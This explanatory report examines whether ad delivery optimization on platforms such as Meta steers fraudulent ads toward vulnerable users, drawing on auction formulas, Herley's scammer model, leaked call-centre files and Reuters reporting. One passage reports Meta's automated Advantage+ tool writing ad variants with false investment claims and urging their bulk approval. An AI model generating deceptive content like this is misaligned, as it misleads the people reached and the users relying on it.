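# Ad delivery optimization and the steering of fraudulent ads toward vulnerable users

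## How online ads are delivered, and what counts as a scam ad

Ad delivery optimization is the automated process by which an online platform chooses who sees each paid ad. Platforms such as Facebook, Google and TikTok sell advertisers results as well as space, so they predict who will click, sign up or buy, and show each ad to those people. Some advertisers are fraudsters, who promote investments that do not exist or run shops that never ship anything. People disagree about who sees these ads and why. Some argue that a system built to find the people most likely to respond to an ad will find the most likely victims when the ad is a scam. Others argue that the criminals are the cause, and that the system merely delivers the ads they pay for. Some also accuse the companies of knowing who sees the scam ads and tolerating it. Most of the public evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram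 and WhatsApp. Other platforms also auction their ad space, but their rules and scam problems may differ.

### From the advertiser's order to a person's screen

An advertiser who starts a campaign on Meta picks a business objective, a desired audience and the content of the ad, according to Meta's white paper *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023). The advertiser also sets a budget. The audience can be every adult in a country, or only people of a certain age in one town who have shown an interest in fishing. Choosing who is eligible to see the ad is called ad targeting. The platform then chooses which of those people actually see it, which is called ad delivery. A budget of a few hundred dollars reaches only a small fraction of a national audience, so the platform's choice can matter more than the advertiser's.

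Delivery happens one slot at a time. A person scrolls through Instagram and nears a spot where an ad can go. Meta's system gathers the ads whose audience includes that person, thins them out in several ranking stages and enters the rest in an auction. Each ad gets a score, and the highest score takes the slot. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, an outside audit, write out the scoring rule:

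total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

Meta's own help page on Instagram ads names the same three components, and its 2023 white paper confirms the multiplication. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta engineers, shows the quality term as a separate amount added to the advertiser's side of the score. Meta's *Bidding overview*, updated in June 2026, describes how the bid and the probability of the wanted result combine into an "effective bid".

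The bid is the amount the advertiser is willing to pay for one desired result, such as a sale. Many advertisers set only a budget and let Meta choose a bid for each person, and Meta doesn't report the individual bids or costs. The estimated action rate, or predicted action rate, is the platform's estimate of the chance that a particular person will do what the advertiser wants after seeing the ad. The bid multiplied by this rate is the expected value to the advertiser of showing the ad once. The quality score represents the user's interests. It draws on feedback from people who view or hide the ad, and it is lower for ads with faults such as sensationalized language or too much text in the image.

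Suppose a shoe shop bids $20 for a sale and an online course bids $5 for a sign-up, and their ads have equal quality scores. Anna has a 0.5% chance of buying the shoes and a 3% chance of signing up for the course. For her, the shoe ad scores 10 cents and the course ad 15 cents, so she sees the course ad, although the shop bid four times as much. Ben has a 2% chance of buying the shoes and a 1% chance of signing up, so the shoe ad scores 40 cents, the course ad scores 5 cents, and he sees the shoe ad. The two advertisers could therefore reach different people even if they chose the same audience.

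*Close Enough?* (2022), a study of how to measure the effect of Facebook ads, describes the auction as a modified second-price auction, in which the winner pays only the minimum needed to win. An ad with a high predicted action rate can beat its rivals with a low bid. Apart from whatever the quality score captures, the auction rule does not account for whether the action benefits the person, so critics suspect that it steers scam ads toward susceptible people.

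The goal that the advertiser selects determines what counts as the action. According to Meta's bidding guide, Facebook uses this goal "to decide which people get your ad". Options include link clicks, app installs, completed contact forms, conversations in a messaging app, purchases on an outside website and the total value of purchases. An advertiser who chooses clicks reaches people who click a lot, who may not be the people who buy.

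Because the platform makes these choices, the people who see an ad can differ from the people who were eligible to see it. This difference is called delivery skew. Meta already measures one form of it. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads, the company compares each group's share of an ad's showings with that group's share of all ad showings among the eligible audience over the previous 30 days. In an example from Imana and colleagues, if the eligible split between men and women is 50–50 and the ad's actual split is 40–60, the skew is 0.1, because a tenth of the showings would have to move to restore the balance. In this report, steering means delivery skew that sends scam ads disproportionately to people who are easier to defraud. It is harder to measure than skew by gender because user profiles don't record how easily someone can be defrauded.

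### Conversion reports, lookalikes and automated audiences

The predictions depend on feedback. Instagram explains that its models get better at predicting the action rate as more people view an ad, react to it or go on to buy. The first people to respond therefore influence who sees the ad next. The action an advertiser pays to obtain is called a conversion, and many conversions happen on the advertiser's own website, outside Meta's apps. The advertiser usually installs tracking code there that reports when a visitor fills in a form or pays. A fraudulent shop can send the same reports as an honest one, because the code reports a payment before anyone knows whether the parcel will arrive.

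Advertisers can also use their own data, such as a list of email addresses or past visitors to a website. The people on the list form a custom audience, and Meta can build a lookalike audience of other people who resemble them. A scammer's list could consist of earlier victims. Lookalike audiences combine targeting and delivery, since the platform works out what the people on the advertiser's list have in common.

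In recent years Meta has taken over more of the choice of who sees an ad. Meta's *Advantage+ Audience*, a guide for developers, describes a setting that searches the broadest possible audience for people who will respond. It treats only location, language, a minimum age and any custom lists of people to exclude as fixed limits. Since version 23 of Meta's advertising interface, the setting has been on by default for new campaigns if the advertiser leaves the usual audience options unchanged. Other advertisers must explicitly accept or refuse it. With the setting on, an advertiser can raise the minimum age no higher than 25 and cannot set a maximum age. The delivery system then determines whether the ad goes mainly to people of 30 or of 70.

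Meta can also show ads to people outside an advertiser's lookalike audience. Meta's *Advantage lookalike*, a June 2026 guide, describes a setting that allows this and is on by default wherever the campaign's objective supports it. For some goals, advertisers cannot turn the expansion off. Jon Loomer's *When Your Targeting Inputs Are Only Suggestions*, a guide for people who run ads, explains that Meta used to treat a lookalike audience as a suggestion only when the advertiser was maximizing the number or value of conversions, but extended this to nine goals in late 2025. The platform has the most control under default targeting, in which the advertiser leaves all adults in a country eligible and the platform alone chooses who sees the ad. Default targeting makes a useful test because the advertiser's choice of audience cannot explain why one age group sees the ad more than another.

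The predictions are improving. Meta (2026) describes a new ad-ranking model with around a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns from data. It uses long histories of each person's behavior and still ranks ads in well under a second. Meta reports that since the model launched on Instagram in late 2025, conversions have risen by 3% and the click-through rate by 5% among the users it covers. These figures are for advertising in general, so they don't show whether scam ads benefited as much as honest ones.

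### What makes an ad a scam

A scam ad is a paid ad meant to obtain money or personal data by deceit. *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*, Cavaglieri's article for the British consumer group Which?, describes some current kinds. One uses the logo of a supermarket or hardware chain to offer a "mystery box" for the price of postage, then collects card details and may sign the buyer up for a costly monthly subscription. Another shows a doctored video of a celebrity recommending a cryptocurrency. Such campaigns can be inexpensive. Scammers spent a little over £21,000 in a month on one set of more than 250 ads with deepfakes of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer.

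Several kinds of unwelcome ads fall outside the definition of a scam ad. Clickbait promises more than the linked page delivers, but the reader usually loses only time, and Instagram treats it as a quality problem. Ads for prohibited goods or services break the law or the platform's rules but don't necessarily deceive anyone. For example, an unlicensed casino may pay its winners. A loan ad that openly states a ruinous interest rate may be predatory but lawful. These groups can overlap with scams, as when a bogus health supplement is also a banned product.

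Platforms' own rules set a different standard, and a count of ads that break them can miss many that police would call fraud. In late 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta a list of 146 scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff found that only 23% of them broke the company's rules. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to an internal presentation. These included offers of 80% off a designer brand, promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as large technology companies.

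### Exposure, susceptibility and loss

Several steps lie between seeing a scam ad and losing money to it. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Unmasking how fraudsters target UK consumers in the digital age* (2024) divides a typical scam into stages: the fraudster picks a target, makes contact, persuades the victim, takes the payment and launders the money. Ad delivery affects the early stages, but much of the persuasion happens later, on a fake website or in a private chat.

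Exposure is the number of scam ads a person sees. Susceptibility is the chance that a person who sees one will be defrauded, and loss is the amount the fraudster takes. A group's expected loss is its exposure multiplied by its susceptibility and its average loss. Suppose that older users see half as many scam ads as younger users, but fall for them twice as often and lose three times as much when they do. Their expected loss is three times as high, even though counting only the ads shown would make younger users look more heavily targeted.

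A vulnerable user is someone who is more likely than average to fall for a scam, or who would be hurt more by losing the money. The two do not always go together. A wary pensioner with £600 in savings may be hard to fool but could still be ruined by a single mistake. Age, income and other group characteristics are only rough signs of either.

### The scale of the problem

The best-known figures come from internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described in November 2025, in reporting reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to a December 2024 document, Meta's platforms show users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. This figure counts showings, so one ad that reaches a million people counts a million times. Another document gives the annual revenue from these ads as about $7 billion.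 Together, the figures imply that Meta earns roughly an eighth of a cent per showing.

The larger and more disputed figure is a projection that 10.1% of Meta's revenue in 2024, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods together. This includes ads for illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products, so it is wrong to quote the $16 billion as income from scams alone. Subtracting the $7 billion for "higher risk" scam ads does not isolate the non-scam income either, because the remainder would still include scam ads with weaker signs of fraud.

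Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that it included many legitimate ads and that the company later found the true share to be lower, but he declined to give the corrected number, so outsiders can't tell how far off the estimate was. Meta's managers still used the estimate to plan, aiming to cut the share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, though users can report only the scams they recognize.

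Some of Meta's internal estimates cover more than advertising. Its staff estimated that there were 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, such as fake dating profiles and bogus Marketplace listings. In a May 2025 presentation, Meta's safety staff estimated that one in three successful American scams involved the company's platforms in some way. This broad measure could include a fraud that began with a hijacked account or moved to WhatsApp partway through. An internal review in April 2025 of online communities where fraudsters discuss their trade concluded: "It is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google." The review did not explain why, and ease of advertising does not measure how many people either company's scam ads reach.

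Britain's Payment Systems Regulator linked Meta to 54% of payment-scam cases in 2023 and 18% of the money lost. The Reuters reporting reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes gives the 54% as a share of losses instead. The data come from the 14 largest banking groups and cover only scams in which the victim made a bank transfer. Victims told their bank where they thought the scam had started, and the regulator counted any platform through which the fraudster made contact or on which the victim saw an ad or a profile. Meta's total includes WhatsApp and Facebook Marketplace. The regulator's own case study involves no ad. The victim transferred more than £2,000 after seeing a post praising cryptocurrency on a friend's account, which a fraudster had hacked.

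The gap between cases and money is large enough to change the picture. Dividing the regulator's totals gives the averages in the last column.

| UK bank-transfer scams, 2023 | Share of cases | Share of money lost | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100% | 100% | £1,530 |
| Began on Meta platforms | 54% | 18% | £525 |
| Began by phone call or text | 12% | 31% | £3,975 |
| Began by email | 2% | 10% | £8,850 |
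| Purchase scams, any origin | 68% | 21% | £476 |
| Investment scams, any origin | 6% | 24% | £6,422 |

Most of the Meta cases were purchase scams, in which the victim pays for something that never arrives. These scams are common and usually involve small sums. Google Search accounted for 2% of cases. The regulator did not list TikTok separately, so the data cannot be used to rank all the large platforms.

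Newer British figures come from the Payments Association (2026), a trade body for payment firms, which puts losses to bank-transfer scams in 2024 at £450.7 million. According to The Paypers' *Payments Association demands shared liability for APP fraud originating on digital platforms*, the same white paper reports losses of more than £250 million in the first half of 2025, with about two-thirds of cases starting on online platforms. The association has a financial interest in the issue, because British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of such scams since October 2024, and it wants the platforms to share the cost.

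## The view that optimization itself finds the victims

The people who respond to a scam ad are mostly people it has fooled, so a system that gets better at finding responders also gets better at finding victims. This is the core of the argument that optimization itself steers scam ads toward vulnerable users. It can happen without anyone intending it, as the fraudster pursues money and the platform tries to give its advertisers what they pay for.

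Earlier warnings described fraudsters who search for victims themselves. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), a law article, points out that the data mining that identifies an expectant mother as a likely buyer of life insurance might also reveal that she is "unusually gullible". *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2026) likewise describes fraudsters who use consumer data to pick out vulnerable groups and tailor scams to them. Delivery optimization lets fraudsters reach victims without having such information, because under default targeting the platform chooses who sees their ads.

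### The feedback loop

The argument has four steps.

1. A fraudster advertises a fake investment and tells the platform which action to aim for: a completed form, a message or a first deposit. Whenever someone takes that step, the fraudster's page reports a conversion.
2. The platform's model compares the people who took the step with those who saw the ad and didn't. It can draw on each person's history, so it may pick up patterns that nobody has named, such as a habit of clicking on offers of quick money late at night.
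3. The predicted action rate rises for other people with the same patterns, so the ad now wins more auctions for them and fewer for everyone else.
4. Some of these new viewers also respond. Their responses become fresh training data, and the next predictions are more accurate.

Ad delivery optimization can steer scam ads toward vulnerable users without measuring gullibility. An honest shoe shop benefits from the same feedback loop, but its customers receive the shoes they paid for. In a scam, the action counted as a success is the victim's first mistake, so one interpretation treats steering as the optimization of a proxy objective.

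A fraudster who starts with no particular victim in mind can also learn from the campaign, within days, who is responding. According to *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), a study of Facebook's ad delivery, platforms give advertisers performance reports, which may show by age, sex or region who saw an ad and who clicked.

Meta's internal documents describe part of this loop. According to Reuters reporting reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, people who click on one scam ad tend to see more of them, because the personalization system picks ads to suit each person's interests. This supports the claim that responding to one scam raises exposure to others, but only for clicks, and Reuters gives no figure for the increase. It also does not show whether the system finds susceptible people who have never clicked on a scam ad. A study of a panel of Facebook users helps to test that.

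There is less evidence from other platforms. *Conspiracy Brokers* (2022) found that deceptive or predatory ads made up 15% of ad impressions on YouTube conspiracy videos and 1.4% on ordinary ones, but advertisers may have chosen those audiences themselves.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A fraudster advertises a fake investment to 1,000,000 eligible adults. Of these, 20,000 (2%) are susceptible, and each has a 1% chance of leaving a phone number after seeing the ad. The other 980,000 each have a 0.01% chance. The fraudster bids $20 for each phone number (a "lead"). Rival advertisers will pay $20 for a thousand views, whoever the viewers are.

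A thousand views produce ten leads among susceptible people, worth $200 to the fraudster, but only a tenth of a lead among everyone else, worth $2. If predictions are accurate and quality scores are equal, the scam ad easily wins the auctions for susceptible people and loses the rest. The winner pays only what it takes to beat the next bid, about $20 per thousand views, so a $400 budget buys 20,000 views, and the number of leads depends on who sees them.

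| Who sees the ad | Views by susceptible people | Leads | Ad cost per lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of eligible adults | 400 | about 6 | $67 |
| An audience that is 25% susceptible | 5,000 | about 52 | $8 |
| Susceptible people only | 20,000 | 200 | $2 |

The middle row is the most realistic, since no real predictor is perfect. About 50 of the 52 leads come from susceptible people, and the fraudster gets almost nine times as many leads as from a random audience. A survey of everyone who saw the ad might still suggest poor targeting, because three-quarters of the views go to people who are not susceptible.

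In this example, the scam would also lose money without the platform's predictions, because a thousand random viewers cost $20 and are worth only about $6 to the fraudster. To break even, the ad needs an audience in which at least 9% of viewers are susceptible, four and a half times their share of the population. Real scams differ, and one that fools a fifth of the people who see it could make money from almost any audience, so steering would matter much less.

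The auction does not correct for the harm. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) models each bidder as having a private value for winning, *v*, and an effect on other people, *e*, that the bidder ignores. The benefit to society is *v* + *e*, but a standard auction ranks bidders by *v* alone. The highest bidder can therefore win however large the harm, as in one of the paper's examples, an ad for scam medications. The model leaves out the quality score, which could partly penalize harmful ads if enough viewers hide or report them. But people who believe an ad have little reason to report it until they have lost money.

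A fraudster's income is the victim's loss, so the fraudster can afford to bid most for the people who stand to lose most. Fraud differs in this way from the pollution that economists usually have in mind, since a carmaker earns nothing extra when its exhaust fumes do more damage.

### Herley's model of the choosy scammer

Fraudsters had to find likely victims long before platforms could do it for them. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, by the Microsoft researcher Herley (2012), treats finding them as a classification problem. Most scams take some effort per target. An email costs almost nothing to send, but each reply begins a long correspondence, and most people who reply are false positives for the fraudster because they eventually realize what is going on and drop out.

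The model has a population of *N* people, of whom a fraction *d* are viable, meaning that they will actually pay if the fraudster pursues them. Herley calls *d* the victim density. Each viable target brings a net gain *G*, and each attempt on anyone else wastes a cost *C*. If the fraudster pursues a fraction *t* of the viable people and a fraction *f* of the others, the expected return is:

return = (*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*) × *N*

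Pursuing everyone makes money only if *d* is greater than *C* / (*G* + *C*). If 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs. Otherwise, the fraudster has to be selective. Herley assumes that the fraudster can score each person on whatever is observable and pursue only those above a cutoff. A high cutoff misses many viable people, while a low one wastes effort on people who aren't viable.

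The most profitable cutoff depends heavily on victim density. In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times the cost of a failure, and the scores rank a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable, the fraudster profits most by pursuing 82% of the viable people and 18% of the others. If one in a hundred is viable, those shares fall to 34% and 1.3%. This tenfold fall in density reduces the number of victims about 24-fold, because the fraudster pursues a smaller share of a smaller group.

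This explains why emails about stolen millions are so absurd. In an online catalog of such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country, although "Nigerian scam" was already a common search term. Fraudsters can't observe gullibility directly, so they send an email that puts off everyone else and leaves gullible people to identify themselves by replying. A more believable story would bring in more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but the fraudster would waste so much time on people who never would that profits would fall.

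Ad delivery can take over the scoring of potential victims. Herley's fraudster has very little data for this. An accurate score might require hundreds of known victims as examples, but when victims are rare, the fraudster can't find that many without an accurate score. Fraudsters could in theory pool their records, but they are competitors and have no reason to share. A large platform holds long histories of its users' behavior and sees how they respond to a vast number of ads, so its model can in principle apply patterns from one fraudster's campaign to another's. The platform also sets the cutoff, because the ad stops winning auctions once a person's predicted value falls below what rival advertisers will pay.

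Better scoring matters most when victims are rare. The table below applies Herley's curves to a scam in which a success earns 100 times what a failure costs, and shows the share of viable people a scammer can profitably pursue.

| How often the score ranks a viable person above a non-viable one | If 1 in 10,000 people is viable | If 1 in 100,000 people is viable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.2% | 0.19% |
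| 95% | 20.6% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 59.4% | 32.1% |

Herley drew the hopeful conclusion from such figures that most people who would fall for a scam never encounter it, because finding them costs too much. If the steering argument is right, platforms weaken this protection. For the rarer kind of victim, improving accuracy from 90% to 99% makes about 170 times as many people worth pursuing. Nobody outside the platforms knows how accurately their models rank people by susceptibility to a scam, so the table shows how large the effect could be rather than what has happened.

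The fraudster still has to make the phone calls and do most of the persuading, so the wording of the ad still matters as a filter. Filtering this way costs more with ads than with email, because sending an absurd email to a million people is nearly free, whereas an advertiser usually pays for every view, including views by people who laugh at the ad. If delivery finds the gullible people, the ad can be more plausible, but a plausible ad also attracts people who will hang up on the salesman.

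### What affiliate marketers say and what they earn

In March 2018, Zeke Faux of Bloomberg Businessweek published a report on affiliate marketers, who earn commissions by finding customers for other people's products. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2018) described the marketers in the report as con men who use Facebook, Twitter and Instagram to promote get-rich schemes, self-help scams and bogus health remedies. The affiliates said Facebook found the buyers for them. One of them said, "They go out and find the morons for me," a remark BuzzFeed News later repeated in its own investigation.

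The remark closely matches the theory, and it comes from someone whose income depended on the results. But it is one marketer's boast, with no figures comparing Facebook's choice of audience with anyone else's. In a later investigation that drew on people who had worked on Facebook's ads, BuzzFeed News blamed both the company's powerful ad tools and its lax enforcement for attracting dishonest affiliates. If both did, the affiliates' preference for Facebook does not show how much delivery contributed. Voluum, a company in Faux's report that sells tracking software to affiliates, replied that shady advertisers are "few among many" and that television, radio and billboards have them too, which may be true, although billboards do not collect data on who was fooled.

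Better evidence on money comes from Scam Empire, a 2025 investigation based on files leaked from two separate groups of call centers that sold fake investments. One group operated from Georgia and the other from Israel and several European countries. The files total almost two terabytes, according to the *Scam Empire FAQ* published by Qurium, a nonprofit that does technical investigations for journalists. Qurium analyzed how the call centers found their victims.

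In the Israeli-European network, affiliates placed ads on Facebook, Instagram, X and Microsoft's MSN, often with a celebrity's face. Qurium's *THE HUNT* traces what happened after someone clicked. The person reached a page about an investment and left a phone number, and a salesman called and talked them into a first deposit of about $250. The network then paid the affiliate about $1,000. It could afford to pay more than the first deposit because it expected the average victim to deposit at least $14,000 in the end. OCCRP's *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* confirms that affiliates earned money for each lead that ended in a deposit. The Financial Mirror separately describes a marketer who received at least €1,000 for one victim's details.

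Qurium (2025) reports that the payment varied by country, with $1,350 for a victim in Canada and $1,250 for one in Spain. It attributes the differences to how much money the network expected people in each country to have. This fits the point that a fraudster can pay more for a victim with more to lose. The network paid affiliates at least $11 million in 12 months, which would mean roughly 11,000 new depositors at $1,000 each.

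About one in 14 people who registered made a deposit. At $1,000 per depositor, each registration was therefore worth about $71 to the affiliate on average, more than three times the $20 bid in the worked example. Affiliates would earn twice as much per registration if they found people twice as likely to deposit, so they had a strong reason to tell ad platforms accurately which people became depositors. Qurium does not say whether they did. Some victims also came through text messages, paid influencers and pop-up ads, and a social platform's delivery system had no part in choosing them.

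### The Reuters test and automated ad variants

Meta's tools can change the ad itself as well as its audience. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters tested the company's rules against get-rich-quick schemes by placing ads that showed cash and cryptocurrency raining down on a man at a computer. Horwitz cleared the text with lawyers and limited it to asking whether viewers wanted to earn 10% a week on their money, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year.

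According to Horwitz's account, reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's automated ad system, Advantage+, generated 10 variants of the ad with new text and new images, including artificial people of different ethnicities. One variant began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system". Advantage+ suggested that Horwitz approve all the variants at once, after which it would test them against each other and direct the money to the best performers. Horwitz declined because some of the new claims were false and Reuters forbids its reporters to make false statements.

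The original ad could have appealed to anyone greedy or curious, but the new line about living from paycheck to paycheck appeals especially to people who are short of money, for whom losing $250 would be serious. Meta's software probably did not select the line for that reason. Honest lenders and employers use similar language, and a text generator trained on successful ads would tend to reproduce it. This is the kind of unintended result we would expect if the steering argument is right.

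Even without the variants, the ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. More than three dozen people got in touch, or roughly one for every 550 who saw the ads. One was a man in North Carolina who had been "up all night looking for work". Horwitz told each of them that the offer was a test and too good to be true.

The test shows that Meta's tools will help write and refine an ad for an implausible investment. Horwitz never ran the improved ads, so the test does not show that they would have fooled more people. It also does not show that delivery favored vulnerable people, because Horwitz published no breakdown of the audience by income or age and had no honest ad on the same budget for comparison.

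Automated testing could still strengthen the feedback loop. In May 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, talked about generating 4,000 versions of an ad and testing them to find the one that works best. But when Meta compares two ads, it may show them to different kinds of people. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) cites earlier research that found such differences by age and gender in Meta's own comparison tests. The winning version may therefore win partly because of who saw it. For a scam, the test would select the combination of wording and viewers that produced the most responses, and the fraudster would not need to understand why it worked.

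### Premises that could fail

The argument depends on the conversion reports being accurate. Fraudsters have good reason to report conversions truthfully, because false reports would send their ads to the wrong people. Noise is a more likely problem, since some people fill in forms out of curiosity or give false names, and some fraudsters may ask the platform for cheap clicks instead of leads.

Herley proposes deliberately making this problem worse for fraudsters by feeding them plausible targets who will never pay. In one version of the model, cutting the share of viable targets from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 reduces the number of victims 45-fold, and cutting it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million reduces it 3,500-fold. On an ad platform, false leads could also corrupt the data from which the ad delivery model learns, in addition to wasting the callers' time.

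The system also needs to collect enough data before the platform removes the ad. In the worked example, $400 spent on a random audience yields about six leads, far too few to reveal a pattern. Collecting 300 leads that way would cost about $20,000. If Meta removes most scam ads within hours, the system might never get enough leads from any new campaign to learn whom to target.

Meta says that its systems blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese business partners over 18 months, usually before any user saw them. Ads that nobody sees produce no conversions for the delivery system to learn from, but some ads stay up for a long time. Meta bans an advertiser outright only if its automated systems estimate at least a 95% chance of fraud. Ads from its large Chinese agencies stay up while a person reviews them, which can take days. An internal document cited in the Reuters reporting called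 that delay "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives by gaining massive impressions".

Removing an advertiser may not erase what the model has learned, either. Meta's documents indicate that people who click on one scam ad go on to see more of them. If so, some of the relevant information is in the users' histories, where the next fraudster's campaign can benefit from it. A new scam's targeting may therefore be better than random from the start. How much better is unknown, but it largely determines whether quick removal is enough to break the loop.

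The view's weakest assumption is probably that the people most likely to respond to an ad are also the most likely to lose money. Suppose that 10,000 views among bargain hunters produce 100 completed forms and two deposits, while 10,000 views among lonely retirees produce 30 forms and six deposits. If the fraudster reports forms, the system will favor the bargain hunters and steer the ad away from the people most at risk, since the retirees are three times as likely to pay. If the fraudster reports deposits, the system will favor the retirees.

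In the leaked records, 13 of every 14 people who registered never made a deposit, so a completed form was a poor sign that a person would lose money. A first deposit is a better sign, but still a weak guide to the final loss. According to Qurium's *THE MILKING*, a victim who had paid the first $250 moved to a "retention" department, where a supposed trading expert called the next day and tried to build a personal relationship. Most of the losses came at this stage. The amount depended on the victim's savings and the caller's persuasiveness, and neither appears in an ordinary report of a first deposit.

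## The view that criminals, not delivery systems, are the cause

Meta blames scam ads on the people who place them. In a statement to Which?, the company called scammers "persistent criminals" and said "ruthless cross-border criminal networks" are often behind the scams. On this view, the delivery system handles a scam ad like any other until someone catches it, and any pattern in who sees scam ads comes from the fraudsters' choices or from ordinary differences between users.

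### Organized crime and the platforms' interests

Online fraud is well organized. According to Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025), criminal groups run huge compounds with 300,000 scammers, many of them trafficking victims imprisoned and forced to work. The groups also adapt. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) explains that scammers may use a new account innocently at first, and that their deceptive framing can get past traditional detection systems.

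Some of these groups choose their victims themselves. Meta removed more than 15,000 accounts, pages and other items from one network whose members posed as Japanese women seeking relationships with millennials and older men. Police in Nigeria arrested seven people over a center that allegedly targeted British and American citizens living in Britain. But Meta describes fake profiles and Facebook groups in these cases, not paid ads, so the cases don't show who chooses the audience for a scam ad.

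Much of Meta's response targets the criminals. The company has filed more than 60 lawsuits against people who abuse its platforms, and it shares information with over 50 financial institutions. It also acted against 3.7 million scammers' accounts with help from Singapore police, according to Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026). In October 2026 it joined 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries in an operation against West African networks, which Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) calls the largest of its kind to date. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others signed a voluntary accord against scams in March 2026.

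Meta also argues that it has a commercial reason to fight scams, because they undermine trust in advertising, "the very foundation of our business model". There is some evidence that bad ads hurt the platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, ran an experiment with 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For one group, the extension replaced many of the ads Facebook had picked with ads picked for other people. Over 19 weeks, this group spent 13% less time on Facebook than a control group. However, the replacement ads were merely less relevant. A victim may find a scam ad very relevant until they lose their money, so Meta's incentive is probably weaker against scams that convince people than against scams that annoy them.

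Fraudsters place every scam ad, but the delivery system can still affect who becomes the victim. Blaming criminals is therefore compatible with blaming the delivery system, except as an explanation of why some people see more scam ads than others.

In its two long statements on scams, Meta does not discuss how it chooses who sees an ad. Platforms defend personalization more generally, saying that it shows people ads that interest them and that the same rules apply to every advertiser. Google warns YouTube users that their ads will be less relevant if they choose stronger privacy settings. In *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti write that the industry argues regulation would harm consumers as well as advertisers and publishers.

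Meta's auction formula applies to all ads and does not reward fraud as such. But it can produce very different audiences for different ads, as when it showed Anna the online course and Ben the shoes. Whether that makes delivery legally neutral is a separate question.

### What removals and user reports can show

Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, up from the 134 million it had announced by early December. It took down 92% of them before anyone reported them, so about 13 million stayed up until someone did.

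According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Meta's latest statement, on December 3, 2026, "firmly" rejected the European Commission's preliminary findings that the company had failed to protect users from scam ads. Meta said it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the last year. The ad figure matches the 2025 total, so it is probably not a new count. The account figures don't show a clear trend. Meta reported nearly 12 million accounts for the first half of 2025 and 10.9 million for the whole year, but only the first figure included WhatsApp.

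Removal figures don't measure how many scam ads a company misses. The 92% is a share of the ads that Meta removed, so it leaves out scam ads that Meta never caught. Removals can also rise because scammers are placing more ads. An ad that Meta removes after a million showings counts the same as one that it removes before anybody sees it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of scam ads with billions of showings in the European Union, and Meta could still have removed a very large number of ads.

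User reports are more informative because they come from people who saw the ads. Some of the 58% fall in reports over 18 months is probably a real improvement. In Meta's tests, for example, wider use of facial recognition more than doubled the number of ads caught misusing public figures' faces.

But reports can also fall because scams become more convincing or because reporting is difficult. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta did not give users adequate tools for reporting scam ads.

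Steering could itself reduce reports. Suppose that wary users report one in every 1,000 scam ads they see, and susceptible users one in every 10,000. If 2% of the audience were susceptible, a million showings would produce about 982 reports. If half were susceptible, a million showings would produce 550. Reports would fall by 44%, although the number of scam ads shown would be the same and the harm would probably rise.

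Meta could do much to resolve this by publishing how often people in each age group saw the ads it later removed, since the removal totals contain no information about viewers.

### Other explanations for an uneven audience

Suppose a study finds that people over 60 see more scam ads than people in their thirties. At least four explanations besides steering are possible, and researchers can test each one.

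| Explanation | What we would see if it were the whole story | What steering predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers choose older audiences | No age gap among ads open to all adults | A gap even among those ads |
| Some people click more on everything | A comparable honest ad reaches the same mix of people | The scam ad reaches more susceptible people than the honest one |
| Heavy users see more of every ad | Scam ads are the same share of everyone's ads | Scam ads are a larger share of susceptible people's ads |
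| Scammers buy cheap slots that others don't want | Scam ads go wherever rival bids are low | Susceptible people see more scam ads even when their slots cost the same |

Researchers can test the first explanation using ads with default targeting, provided they can see which audience each advertiser selected. Advertisers can still influence the audience through an ad's content, since an ad about pensions will interest older people whether it is honest or a scam. Researchers should therefore compare a scam ad with an honest ad that has the same subject, budget and goal.

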